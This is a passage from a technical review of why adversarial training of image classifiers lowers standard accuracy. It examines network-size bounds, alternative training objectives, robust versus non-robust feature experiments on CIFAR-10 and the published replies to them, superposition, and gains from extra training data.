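Their main theorem shows that robust accuracy can still require an exponentially large network. For example, suppose a grid of points lies along a table top, with K points in each of d − 1 directions. Each point sits slightly above or below table height, in any pattern, and its label records which. The classes are well separated because neighbouring points are at least 2r apart along the table. A flat boundary at table height classifies every point correctly. But an attacker can move every point to table height, so a robust classifier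 must determine each label from the point's position on the grid, which in effect means memorising K^(d−1) arbitrary labels.

A network with a given number of parameters can produce only a limited number of labellings, so for some patterns, every network with fewer than about (1/2r)^((d−1)/6) parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. For CIFAR-10, this threshold is a number with about 345 digits if 2r is set to 0.212, the distance Yang and colleagues measured.

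Real images may lie near a surface with a much smaller intrinsic dimension k. Li and colleagues show that the required size is then exponential in k instead of d. Their lower bound is about

$$\left(2r\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}$$

With the same CIFAR-10 distance and k = 40, this lower bound is less than one parameter, so it does not rule out any network size. The upper bound has more than 100 digits even if its exponent is only 40. The theorems therefore do not establish how large a robust CIFAR-10 network has to be.

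These are also worst-case results. They show that there is some pattern of labels on which every small network fails, but the labels of photographs aren't arbitrary. The bound also applies to robust error, not standard error. In the grid example, the flat boundary still has perfect standard accuracy, and a learner can find a flat boundary with standard error β from a number of examples proportional to d/β². The theorem doesn't determine how much standard accuracy a small network loses when it is trained against an attacker.

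*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) shows that a network can be robust on its whole training set without losing accuracy on new inputs, although an attacker can still fool it on those new inputs. Li and Li assume that an ordinary network of moderate size has high standard accuracy and that the classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart. They build a classifier that gives the stored label within the budget of each training example and copies the ordinary network everywhere else. This takes only about ND more parameters than the ordinary network, for N examples in D dimensions. They also prove that adversarial training leads a two-layer convolutional network to this kind of solution, on artificial data in which one patch of each input carries the signal.

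The size bounds could thus explain why robust accuracy is so much lower on new images than on the training set, but they don't explain the fall in standard accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Raghunathan and colleagues was perfectly robust on its training images, as this construction would be, but its standard accuracy still fell. Unless the network was too small even for the construction, something other than size must have led training to a less accurate solution.

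Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, study two-layer networks that minimise the ordinary training loss. They prove that, for some data distributions, such networks generalise poorly unless the number of training examples is at least proportional to the width needed to represent the correct classifier. If the same holds for robust training, a task that requires an enormous robust network may also require an enormous training set.

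### Redefining robust error

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attribute the trade-off to the training objective. Suppose a blurred photograph has a 90% probability of showing a cat, and a slightly altered version has a 60% probability. A network that outputs these probabilities gives the best possible answer for both images. Adversarial training still penalises it, because it compares the network's output for the altered image with the original's 90%. The network can reduce the penalty by outputting similar probabilities for both images, which makes it too smooth.

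They propose to compare each answer with the true probabilities at the altered input. With p for the true probabilities, q for the network's and KL for a standard measure of the difference between them, the two errors are

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x')\big) \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)$$

The true probabilities always have a SCORE of zero, so by this measure the best robust classifier is also the most accurate one. This follows from the definition of SCORE and holds even where robustness and accuracy clearly conflict. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the true probabilities at an attacked input favour the wrong label. A classifier that outputs them has a SCORE of zero, even though the attacker fools it almost every time.

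Pang and colleagues avoid this problem for images by assuming that the most likely label stays the same within the budget. Robust accuracy then has its usual meaning, and only the training loss changes. But if the true label probabilities also stay the same within the budget, the two errors are identical. The explanation therefore matters only for images whose label is uncertain, and becomes more uncertain when the image is changed in some directions than in others. Nobody knows how many CIFAR-10 images meet this condition.

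Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs either, so SCORE can't be minimised directly. Pang and colleagues prove a way round this. If a true distance replaces KL, the triangle inequality gives

$$\left|R_{\text{usual}} - C\right| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Reducing the usual error helps at first, but pushing it below C makes SCORE worse. In a one-dimensional simulation, SCORE began to rise at just that point.

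True distances worked badly in practice, so Pang and colleagues used squared error, to which a version of the theorem also applies. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, switching to squared error and capping the loss raised TRADES from 81.47% standard and 49.14% robust accuracy to 83.75% and 49.57%. With standard adversarial training, standard accuracy rose by only 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.2. For a larger network trained with squared error on a million extra synthetic images, reducing the weight on TRADES's robustness term from 6 to 3 raised standard accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% at almost the same robust accuracy. These improvements are useful, but most of the loss in standard accuracy remains, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that there is still a trade-off when data are limited.

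### Hard examples

The objective also treats every training image alike, though some are much harder to learn robustly. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Training without the 10,000 hardest images lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70% and raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%. Training without the 10,000 easiest left standard accuracy almost unchanged and lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

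They also trained networks on each group alone:

| Training images | Ordinary training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard images are almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training but nearly useless for adversarial training, which suggests that a network learns mainly fragile features from them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a network can only memorise these images during adversarial training. As evidence, they report that a network trained without the 5,000 hardest images classified none of them correctly under attack. This result is weaker support than it looks, because they chose those images for being misclassified.

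Their theorems add little to the measurements. They assume that a hard example has no robust feature, only fragile ones and a "memorisation feature" that is strong in training and weak on new data. From this they derive that more hard examples always lower robust accuracy. But in their formulas, the number of hard examples matters only if the classifier has a nonzero bias term. The two classes are mirror images, so the natural bias is zero, which removes the predicted effect.

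Lee and colleagues propose softening the labels of hard images so that the network doesn't have to be fully confident about them. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and left standard accuracy at 87.13%, which improves the trade-off but doesn't recover the lost standard accuracy. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, it raised standard accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 1.6.

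### Feature learning and guidance from ordinary networks

Another possibility is that adversarial training never learns some useful features. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analyse how a two-layer network learns features. Each input in their model combines a few active features, out of a large number d, with noise. They prove that ordinary training reaches nearly perfect standard accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data.

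Each neuron learns mostly one true feature, but gradient descent also leaves it with a tiny weight on each of the others. An ordinary input activates few features, so these tiny weights hardly matter. An attacker can perturb the input along many features at once, so the effects of the tiny weights add up. Adversarial training removes these weights and keeps the main features, which makes the network almost perfectly robust. Linear classifiers can't achieve this robustness on the same data because they can't ignore weak signals, much as Nakkiran's linear classifiers can't round.

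The theorem covers a case with no trade-off, where the adversarially trained network is also accurate. When Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, most neurons' weights changed only slightly in direction, as the theory predicts. But standard accuracy fell from a little over 80% to a little over 65%, which the theory doesn't explain.

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, suggest that adversarial training can lower accuracy by discouraging a network from learning some useful features. Suppose two features indicate "cat", such as ears and whiskers. Most cat pictures show both, but some show only one. If a network has learned to recognize ears, learning whiskers too lets it classify pictures that show only whiskers. In adversarial training, however, a newly learned feature still carries many of the tiny weights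 that an attacker can exploit, so learning it may do more harm on the many pictures that show both features than good on the few that show only whiskers. In their numerical example, where 60% of pictures show both, learning the second feature raises the robust training error by about 0.15. Training then doesn't favor learning that feature, and the network misclassifies ordinary pictures that show only whiskers.

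This is a heuristic argument with hand-picked numbers. It compares the error before and after learning a feature but doesn't prove that gradient descent would stop there.

If the argument is right, an ordinary network that has learned both features could guide a robust one. Zhou and Pei tested five existing methods for training a robust student network on a teacher network's predictions, using an ordinary network as the teacher. With a large student (WideResNet-34-10), all five methods gave higher robust accuracy against PGD than standard adversarial training, and four also gave higher standard accuracy. With a smaller student (ResNet-18), all five gave lower robust accuracy, and only one gave higher standard accuracy. Zhou and Pei infer that the smaller network found the teacher's predictions too hard to learn. The effect of the training objective may therefore depend on network size, though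 the experiment can't rule out that the methods needed different settings for the smaller network.

Their own method starts the robust network from the ordinary network's weights and softens the teacher's predictions. In one configuration, a ResNet-18 reached 86.54% standard and 50.01% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.92% and 43.77% for their standard adversarial training. That baseline's robust accuracy is unusually low. Pang and colleagues got 82.46% and 48.39% from the same architecture with standard adversarial training, so the gain in robust accuracy is probably closer to two points than six. The gain in standard accuracy is about three points over the first baseline and four over the second.

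## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, robust training lowers accuracy because the classifier stops using features that predict the label normally but not under attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographs contain such features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They modified the training images to try to separate fragile features from robust ones, then trained ordinary networks on the modified images and tested them on unmodified ones.

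### Defining the features

A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\text{useful:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

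A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

The earlier example with one strong feature, 10,000 weak ones and a budget of 0.06 contains both robust and non-robust features. The strong feature has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, which an attack lowers only to 0.84. The average of the weak features, scaled to variance 1, has a correlation of 0.95, which an attack turns into −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only correlation in the absence of an attack, so it favours the average of the weak features.

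### Removing the non-robust features

Nobody can list the features of a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used an adversarially trained network as a filter, on the assumption that the features it relies on are mostly robust. They built their "robustified" training set as follows:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Let g(x) stand for the activations in its second-to-last layer, from which the last layer computes the label.
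2. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until its activations were close to g(x).
3. They gave the altered image the label of x.

Suppose x is an image of a truck and the random starting image shows a frog. The finished image is labeled "truck" and produces nearly the same activations in the robust network as x does. Any features that don't affect those activations should still come from the frog image, and because the starting image is random, they don't predict the label.

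As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network. They also built versions of both sets that started from random noise instead of another image. The table gives accuracies on the normal CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
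| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified set (from images) | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robustified set (from noise) | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, control set (from images) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, control set (from noise) | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Training on the robustified sets involved no attacks, yet the resulting networks withstood about half of the attacks at the smaller budget. Ordinary training can therefore produce some robustness if the training images lack non-robust features. The control sets went through the same processing and gave almost no robustness, so the processing alone doesn't explain the result. Stronger attacks, including PGD with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the robust accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Networks whose architecture differed from the filter's gave the same results,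 which makes it unlikely that the images merely encode the filter's weights.

The same table doesn't reliably show how much standard accuracy is lost by removing fragile features. Accuracy was 9.9 points lower after training on the robustified images than on the originals. But it also fell by 7.6 points with the control set built from images, which was supposed to keep the features an ordinary network uses, so most of the fall may come from rewriting the images. The remaining 2.3 points aren't a reliable estimate either, because with the sets built from noise, the control did far worse than the robustified set. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that those control images differ too much from real photographs.

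The filtering was also incomplete. At a budget of 0.5, the network trained on robustified images had 21.85% robust accuracy, compared with 70.90% for the adversarially trained network that served as the filter. For the version built from noise, robust accuracy at the smaller budget was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on test images robustified in the same way, and 48.27% on normal test images. So some of the shortfall is ordinary overfitting, and some comes from the difference between robustified and normal images.

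### Training on non-robust features alone

The paper's other experiment works in the opposite direction. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, keeping the Euclidean norm of the perturbation within 0.5. They then relabelled the image with that wrong class, so a person might see an ordinary picture of a cat labelled "deer". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled test images.

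The two sets differed in how the wrong class was chosen. In the random-label set, each image got a target class at random. In the fixed-label set, each image got the class after its own in the list, so all cats were labeled "deer" and all dogs "frog".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
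| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The fixed-label result is more informative because everything a person can see in the training images matches the wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would call every test cat a deer and score close to zero. To classify cats correctly, a network must have learned from the small perturbations that made the first network classify other images as cats. Those perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

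Ilyas and colleagues checked this by scoring the same network against the shifted labels. It gave the shifted label for 16.2% of test images and the correct one for 43.7%, so the fragile patterns influenced it more than the visible shapes did. The team also built a fixed-label set by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose predictions hardly change within the perturbation budget. Those perturbations should contain few useful fragile patterns, and a new network trained on that set did learn the visible shapes, giving the shifted label for 65.5% of test images and the correct one for 5.8%.

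Because researchers have reused the original test set for years, the networks were also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test images. The networks trained on the random-label and fixed-label sets reached 55% and 44% accuracy, respectively.

Shared fragile features may also explain why an attack on one network often fools another, as the model of Tsipras and colleagues suggested. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set.

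### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment, and published six comments with replies in August 2019. The dispute was about what the results mean. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two initially sceptical commenters independently reproduced the relabelled-image experiments, and that no replication attempt failed.

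**Robust features can leak into the perturbations.** Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, notes that an attack can slightly change even a robust feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the label. The attack then shifts every image labelled "cat" 0.1 towards "cat", and a network can learn from that weak correlation. To measure the effect, Goh trained a new linear classifier on the random-label set using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. It reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so much of the 63.3% above may come from robust features. (Goh compares the figure with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result.) On the fixed-label set, the same method scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. Leakage therefore doesn't explain the fixed-label result,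 and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they designed the fixed-label set with this problem in mind.

**A network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed.** Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those labelled pictures reached 91.04% accuracy on digits. Wallace concludes that the labels transmit information about the network that produced them, a process known as distillation, and that training on the relabelled adversarial examples is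 a special case.

Engstrom and colleagues accept most of Wallace's argument. They reply that a new network can become accurate by distillation only if the features it picks up are good ones, which is what they claim themselves. In their example, a mediocre network labels a horse on a green background "frog". A new network trained on that image still learns the correct association between green and frogs. Networks can learn from visible cues like this in Wallace's mislabelled images. In the fixed-label set, by contrast, the visible content of an image always belongs to a class other than its label, so the useful information has to be in the perturbation.

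The formal definition of a "useful, non-robust" feature is too loose. The comment *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that mixing a robust feature with noise can produce one. For instance, the strong feature from the example above can be added to a pure noise feature with standard deviation 0.01, after both are scaled to variance 1. The mixture still has a correlation of 0.64 with the label, but an attacker can easily reverse its sign, because a shift of 0.06 moves the noise by six standard deviations. The mixture therefore meets the definition even though its fragile part predicts nothing.

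Engstrom and colleagues concede the point about the definition but argue that the experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would change only the noise, so a network trained on the fixed-label set would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the test set, but the network in the experiment did not fail.

**Some adversarial examples contain no useful feature.** Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about the true classes. He trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. He then searched for perturbations that made the target network give the wrong class while the other ten still gave the right one:

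$$\min_{x'}\; L(f, x', y_{\text{wrong}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y_{\text{right}})$$

If a perturbation contained a pattern that really occurs in the wrong class, the ten other networks would probably respond to it. The second term penalises such patterns, which leaves quirks of the target network. The table shows his results on CIFAR-10 with an infinity-norm budget of 8/255.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
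|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the relabelled images: correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network trained on the relabelled images: shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack fooled the target network almost as often as PGD, but its perturbations didn't carry over to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. The pattern was the same with a Euclidean budget of 2.5. The PGD column also shows that the new network in this replication relied on the visible shapes more often than on the fragile patterns, the reverse of the original finding. How much a network relies on fragile features rather than visible shapes evidently depends on the attack, the budget and the architecture.

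Nakkiran also constructed a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted even the wrong labels changed its answer on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if he stopped training after one pass through the data. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, later proved that fitting wrong labels makes a classifier vulnerable in this way for any data distribution.

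Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from features, and that repairing a network's quirks will not remove those. They say they never meant that the dataset alone is responsible. They add that Nakkiran's examples support the link between useful features and transfer, since those examples neither contain useful features nor transfer.

Fixing a vulnerability caused by a quirk of the network, such as a jagged boundary around a mislabelled image, should not lower standard accuracy and may raise it. If the network is vulnerable because it relies on a useful pattern, it may lose accuracy when it stops using that pattern. Both sources of vulnerability exist on CIFAR-10, but the exchange didn't establish how much each contributes to the errors of a robust network.

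### Do the features help with other learning tasks?

All these experiments use supervised learning, which trains a network on labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to methods that learn without labels. They tried three such methods: recognising when two altered views come from the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained each network on robustified or non-robust CIFAR-10 images, then trained a linear classifier on its internal representation and compared the classifier's accuracy with that obtained from a network trained on the original images.

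With the two-view method, robust features gave 79% of the original accuracy and non-robust features 43%. Across all four methods, including supervised learning, the lowest figures were 79% for robust features and 31% for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning rather than "real" features.

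That conclusion has limited bearing on the trade-off, because standard accuracy is itself a measure of supervised classification. A shortcut that works only in supervised classification still raises standard accuracy, and a network that gives it up can lose accuracy. The test also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage, because the visible content of a non-robust image comes from a random starting image and is unrelated to its label. A network that learns to fill in patches or remove noise can do most of that task by modelling the visible content, and gains little from the faint non-robust pattern.

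Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test networks trained on the robustified data. They found 18.93% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. In the infinity norm at 4/255, robust accuracy in one comparison was 12.37%. Networks that learned from robustified images without labels had almost no robust accuracy, as little as 0.23% for the two-view method. The robustified images therefore give a real but small gain in robustness. They still contain plenty that an attacker can exploit, so the standard accuracy of networks trained on them can't be taken as the accuracy that robust features alone would allow.

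### Superposition

A more recent proposal attributes the weakness to how a network stores its features. Each layer represents an image as a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Many researchers believe that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains that an n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions. A layer that represents more than n features must therefore use directions that overlap, which is called superposition.

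Overlap causes interference. If feature i is active with strength a_i along direction v_i, and all directions have length 1, then the reading for feature j is

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is the interference from other features. Suppose feature j overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. An ordinary image activates only a few of them, say three at full strength, which adds at most 0.3 to the reading. An attacker who can change each feature by only 0.1 can add 0.1 by changing feature j itself and another 1.0 by changing the 100 others together. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, many tiny weights add up under attack in a similar way.

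*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed, but left open how far this applies in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers, then tries to reconstruct them. It represents more features when each one is active less often. As they made features rarer, superposition and vulnerability mostly rose together, with a dip when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

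Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, because nobody can yet count the features in a real network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features, and found that these worked better on adversarially trained networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did. Both results fit the proposal, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition in a real network to test its effect on robustness.

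*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a test. It used an artificial task in which the network had either fewer internal dimensions than classes or the same number. When the numbers were equal, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example, but when there were fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their direction closely matched the one predicted from the overlaps between features. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, though Stevinson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown it to be necessary.

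They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, so interference between classes in the last layer explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions there. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, brought the correlation back up to 0.79 by reducing the number of dimensions the network used. Interference in earlier layers could still matter, but measuring it would require first finding the features there.

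Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is fundamental, because superposition lets a network act like a much larger one and a robust network would have to give that up. But this holds only for a network of fixed size, because a wider network could store the same features with less overlap. On this account, larger networks should recover the lost accuracy. In the experiment with vision transformers, widening the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the interference and raised standard accuracy from 58.7% to 89.3%. Non-robust features in the data would remain fragile however wide the network was. Stevinson and colleagues describe a similar contrast, in which superposition could make the same feature robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what its direction overlaps with.

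Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts. He used the same kind of toy network with 100 features, but multiplied 30 of them by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the small ones non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 small features, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. The adversarially trained network had fewer features left to store, so superposition fell.

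The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the typical input's length, which is more than four times the largest value a small feature could take. The small features also contribute very little to the reconstruction error, so dropping them barely increases it. Because the toy network doesn't classify anything, the experiment can't show whether dropping fragile features lowers standard accuracy.

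### From useful features to lost accuracy

The fixed-label experiment is good evidence that CIFAR-10 contains fragile features that are useful on their own, and that ordinary networks can learn them. Explaining the trade-off also requires showing that a network which already uses the robust features becomes less accurate without the fragile ones, because a feature that is useful alone may add nothing to the others. Suppose robust features are enough to classify 90 of 100 images correctly, and fragile features are enough to classify 60. If the 60 are all among the 90, the network can drop the fragile features without losing accuracy, but if they include the other ten, dropping the fragile features could lower its accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

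Ilyas and colleagues give an example showing that the existence of useful non-robust features doesn't imply a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Two classes differ in a robust feature and a non-robust one. Ordinary training uses both and draws a boundary that classifies every example correctly but passes too close to some of them. Robust training ignores the non-robust feature and finds a boundary that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

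In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%. A better version of the robustified set could test whether missing features explain that drop. Ordinary training on its control set, rewritten with all features kept, would have to give about 95% accuracy, to show that the rewriting itself doesn't lower accuracy. Ordinary training on the set without fragile features would have to make a network about as robust as adversarial training does, as evidence that those features were gone. If that network's standard accuracy fell to about 91%, the missing features would explain the loss. If it stayed near 95%, something else about adversarial training would have to be the cause.

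An easier test would look at the images that the ordinary network classifies correctly and the adversarially trained one gets wrong. If fragile features explain the difference, a network trained only on fragile features, such as the one from the fixed-label experiment, should do better on those images than on others of similar difficulty. The test would need several networks of each kind, because two ordinary networks with different starting weights also disagree on some images.

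Neither test would show that the loss is permanent. Ilyas and colleagues note that robust training discards part of the information in each image, and so should need more images to learn equally well. A robust network trained on 50,000 images might lose accuracy without the fragile features, but regain it from robust features alone when trained on millions. Researchers would have to add training data and measure how much accuracy returns to tell whether the loss is permanent or due to a shortage of data.

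## Experiments that add real or generated data

If scarce data cause the trade-off, training a robust network on more images should make it as accurate as an ordinary one on unaltered images. Researchers have tested this on CIFAR-10, first by varying how much of its training set they used, then by adding half a million photographs, and more recently by adding hundreds of millions of generated images. Extra images recover a good part of the lost accuracy, but they help ordinary networks too, so giving them only to the robust network makes the recovery look too large.

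### Two findings that seem to conflict

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when training images were few and lowered it when they were plentiful, which makes extra data look like part of the problem. In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images, and suggested that it could disappear with unlimited data. The experiments differed in several ways:

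| | Tsipras and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, and MNIST in 2019 |
| CIFAR-10 budgets | 80/255 (Euclidean), 4/255 (infinity) | 1/255 to 4/255 (infinity) |
| CIFAR-10 network | A small ResNet | WideResNet-40-2 |
| Training batches | Adversarial images only | Clean and adversarial images, weighted equally |
| CIFAR-10 training images | Up to 50,000 | 1,250 to 50,000 |

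The findings are compatible because Tsipras and colleagues' claim is about which network is more accurate, while Raghunathan and colleagues' is about the size of the difference. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues noted that with about 100 CIFAR-10 images, the robust network could be slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. From 1,250 images upwards it was less accurate, but the difference shrank as the training set grew, so both findings fit a single curve. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives a similar curve when the budget is smaller than a feature's mean, in which the ordinary network's lead grows and then shrinks.

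On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the two teams found nearly the same drop in standard accuracy from adversarial training. At a budget of 2/255, Raghunathan and colleagues measured 94.63% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 92.69% with adversarial training, a gap of 1.9 points. Tsipras and colleagues measured a gap of 2.1 points at that budget when they also mixed clean and adversarial images in each batch.

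On MNIST, both teams saw adversarial training help when images were few, so their dispute there concerns only large training sets.

The teams also disagree about what would happen with more than 50,000 images, which neither experiment tested. Raghunathan and colleagues' extrapolation to a gap of zero is weaker than it looks, because a gap in percentage points tends to shrink whenever both error rates fall. With the full training set at 2/255, their robust network still made 36% more mistakes than the ordinary one. They also tested only small budgets because their small network couldn't fit larger perturbations, so their curve doesn't cover the usual budget of 8/255.

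### Half a million unlabelled photographs

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches, so the rest of that collection is a natural source of extra data. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to find pictures that belonged to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They kept the 50,000 most confident matches for each class, excluding any that closely resembled a test image. They labelled these 500,000 pictures using an ordinary network with 96.0% accuracy, then used TRADES to train a new network on them and the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

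This is robust self-training, which provably removes the loss of accuracy in noiseless linear regression. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proposed a version of it, and Carmon and colleagues call its results comparable to their own.

In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues repeated the experiment with both standard adversarial training and TRADES, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also report results for an ordinary network that used self-training on the same unlabelled images, so it can be compared fairly with the adversarially trained ones.

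| Training method | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Without extra images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points compared with ordinary training. When both networks were trained with extra images, the gap fell to 4.6 points. For TRADES, it fell from 11.2 points to 6.7. In both cases, increasing the number of images elevenfold closed about 40% of the gap, and robust accuracy also rose. If only the adversarially trained network had received the extra images, its gap would seem to fall to 3.4 points.

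The same problem affects the most encouraging result in the 2020 paper. At small budgets, robust self-training reached a standard accuracy of 95.58% (at 1/255) and 95.15% (at 2/255), compared with 94.63% for ordinary training. But the ordinary network was trained without the unlabelled images. Adding them raised the accuracy of the larger ordinary network in the table by 1.2 points, and a similar gain here would make the ordinary network more accurate at both budgets.

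Carmon and colleagues' training curves suggest one way that extra data raises standard accuracy. Without the unlabelled images, robust accuracy on test images began to fall late in training, while standard accuracy was still slowly rising. They therefore had to stop training early to keep the robustness, which lost some standard accuracy. With the unlabelled images, this overfitting didn't occur.

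### Are the images or the labels responsible?

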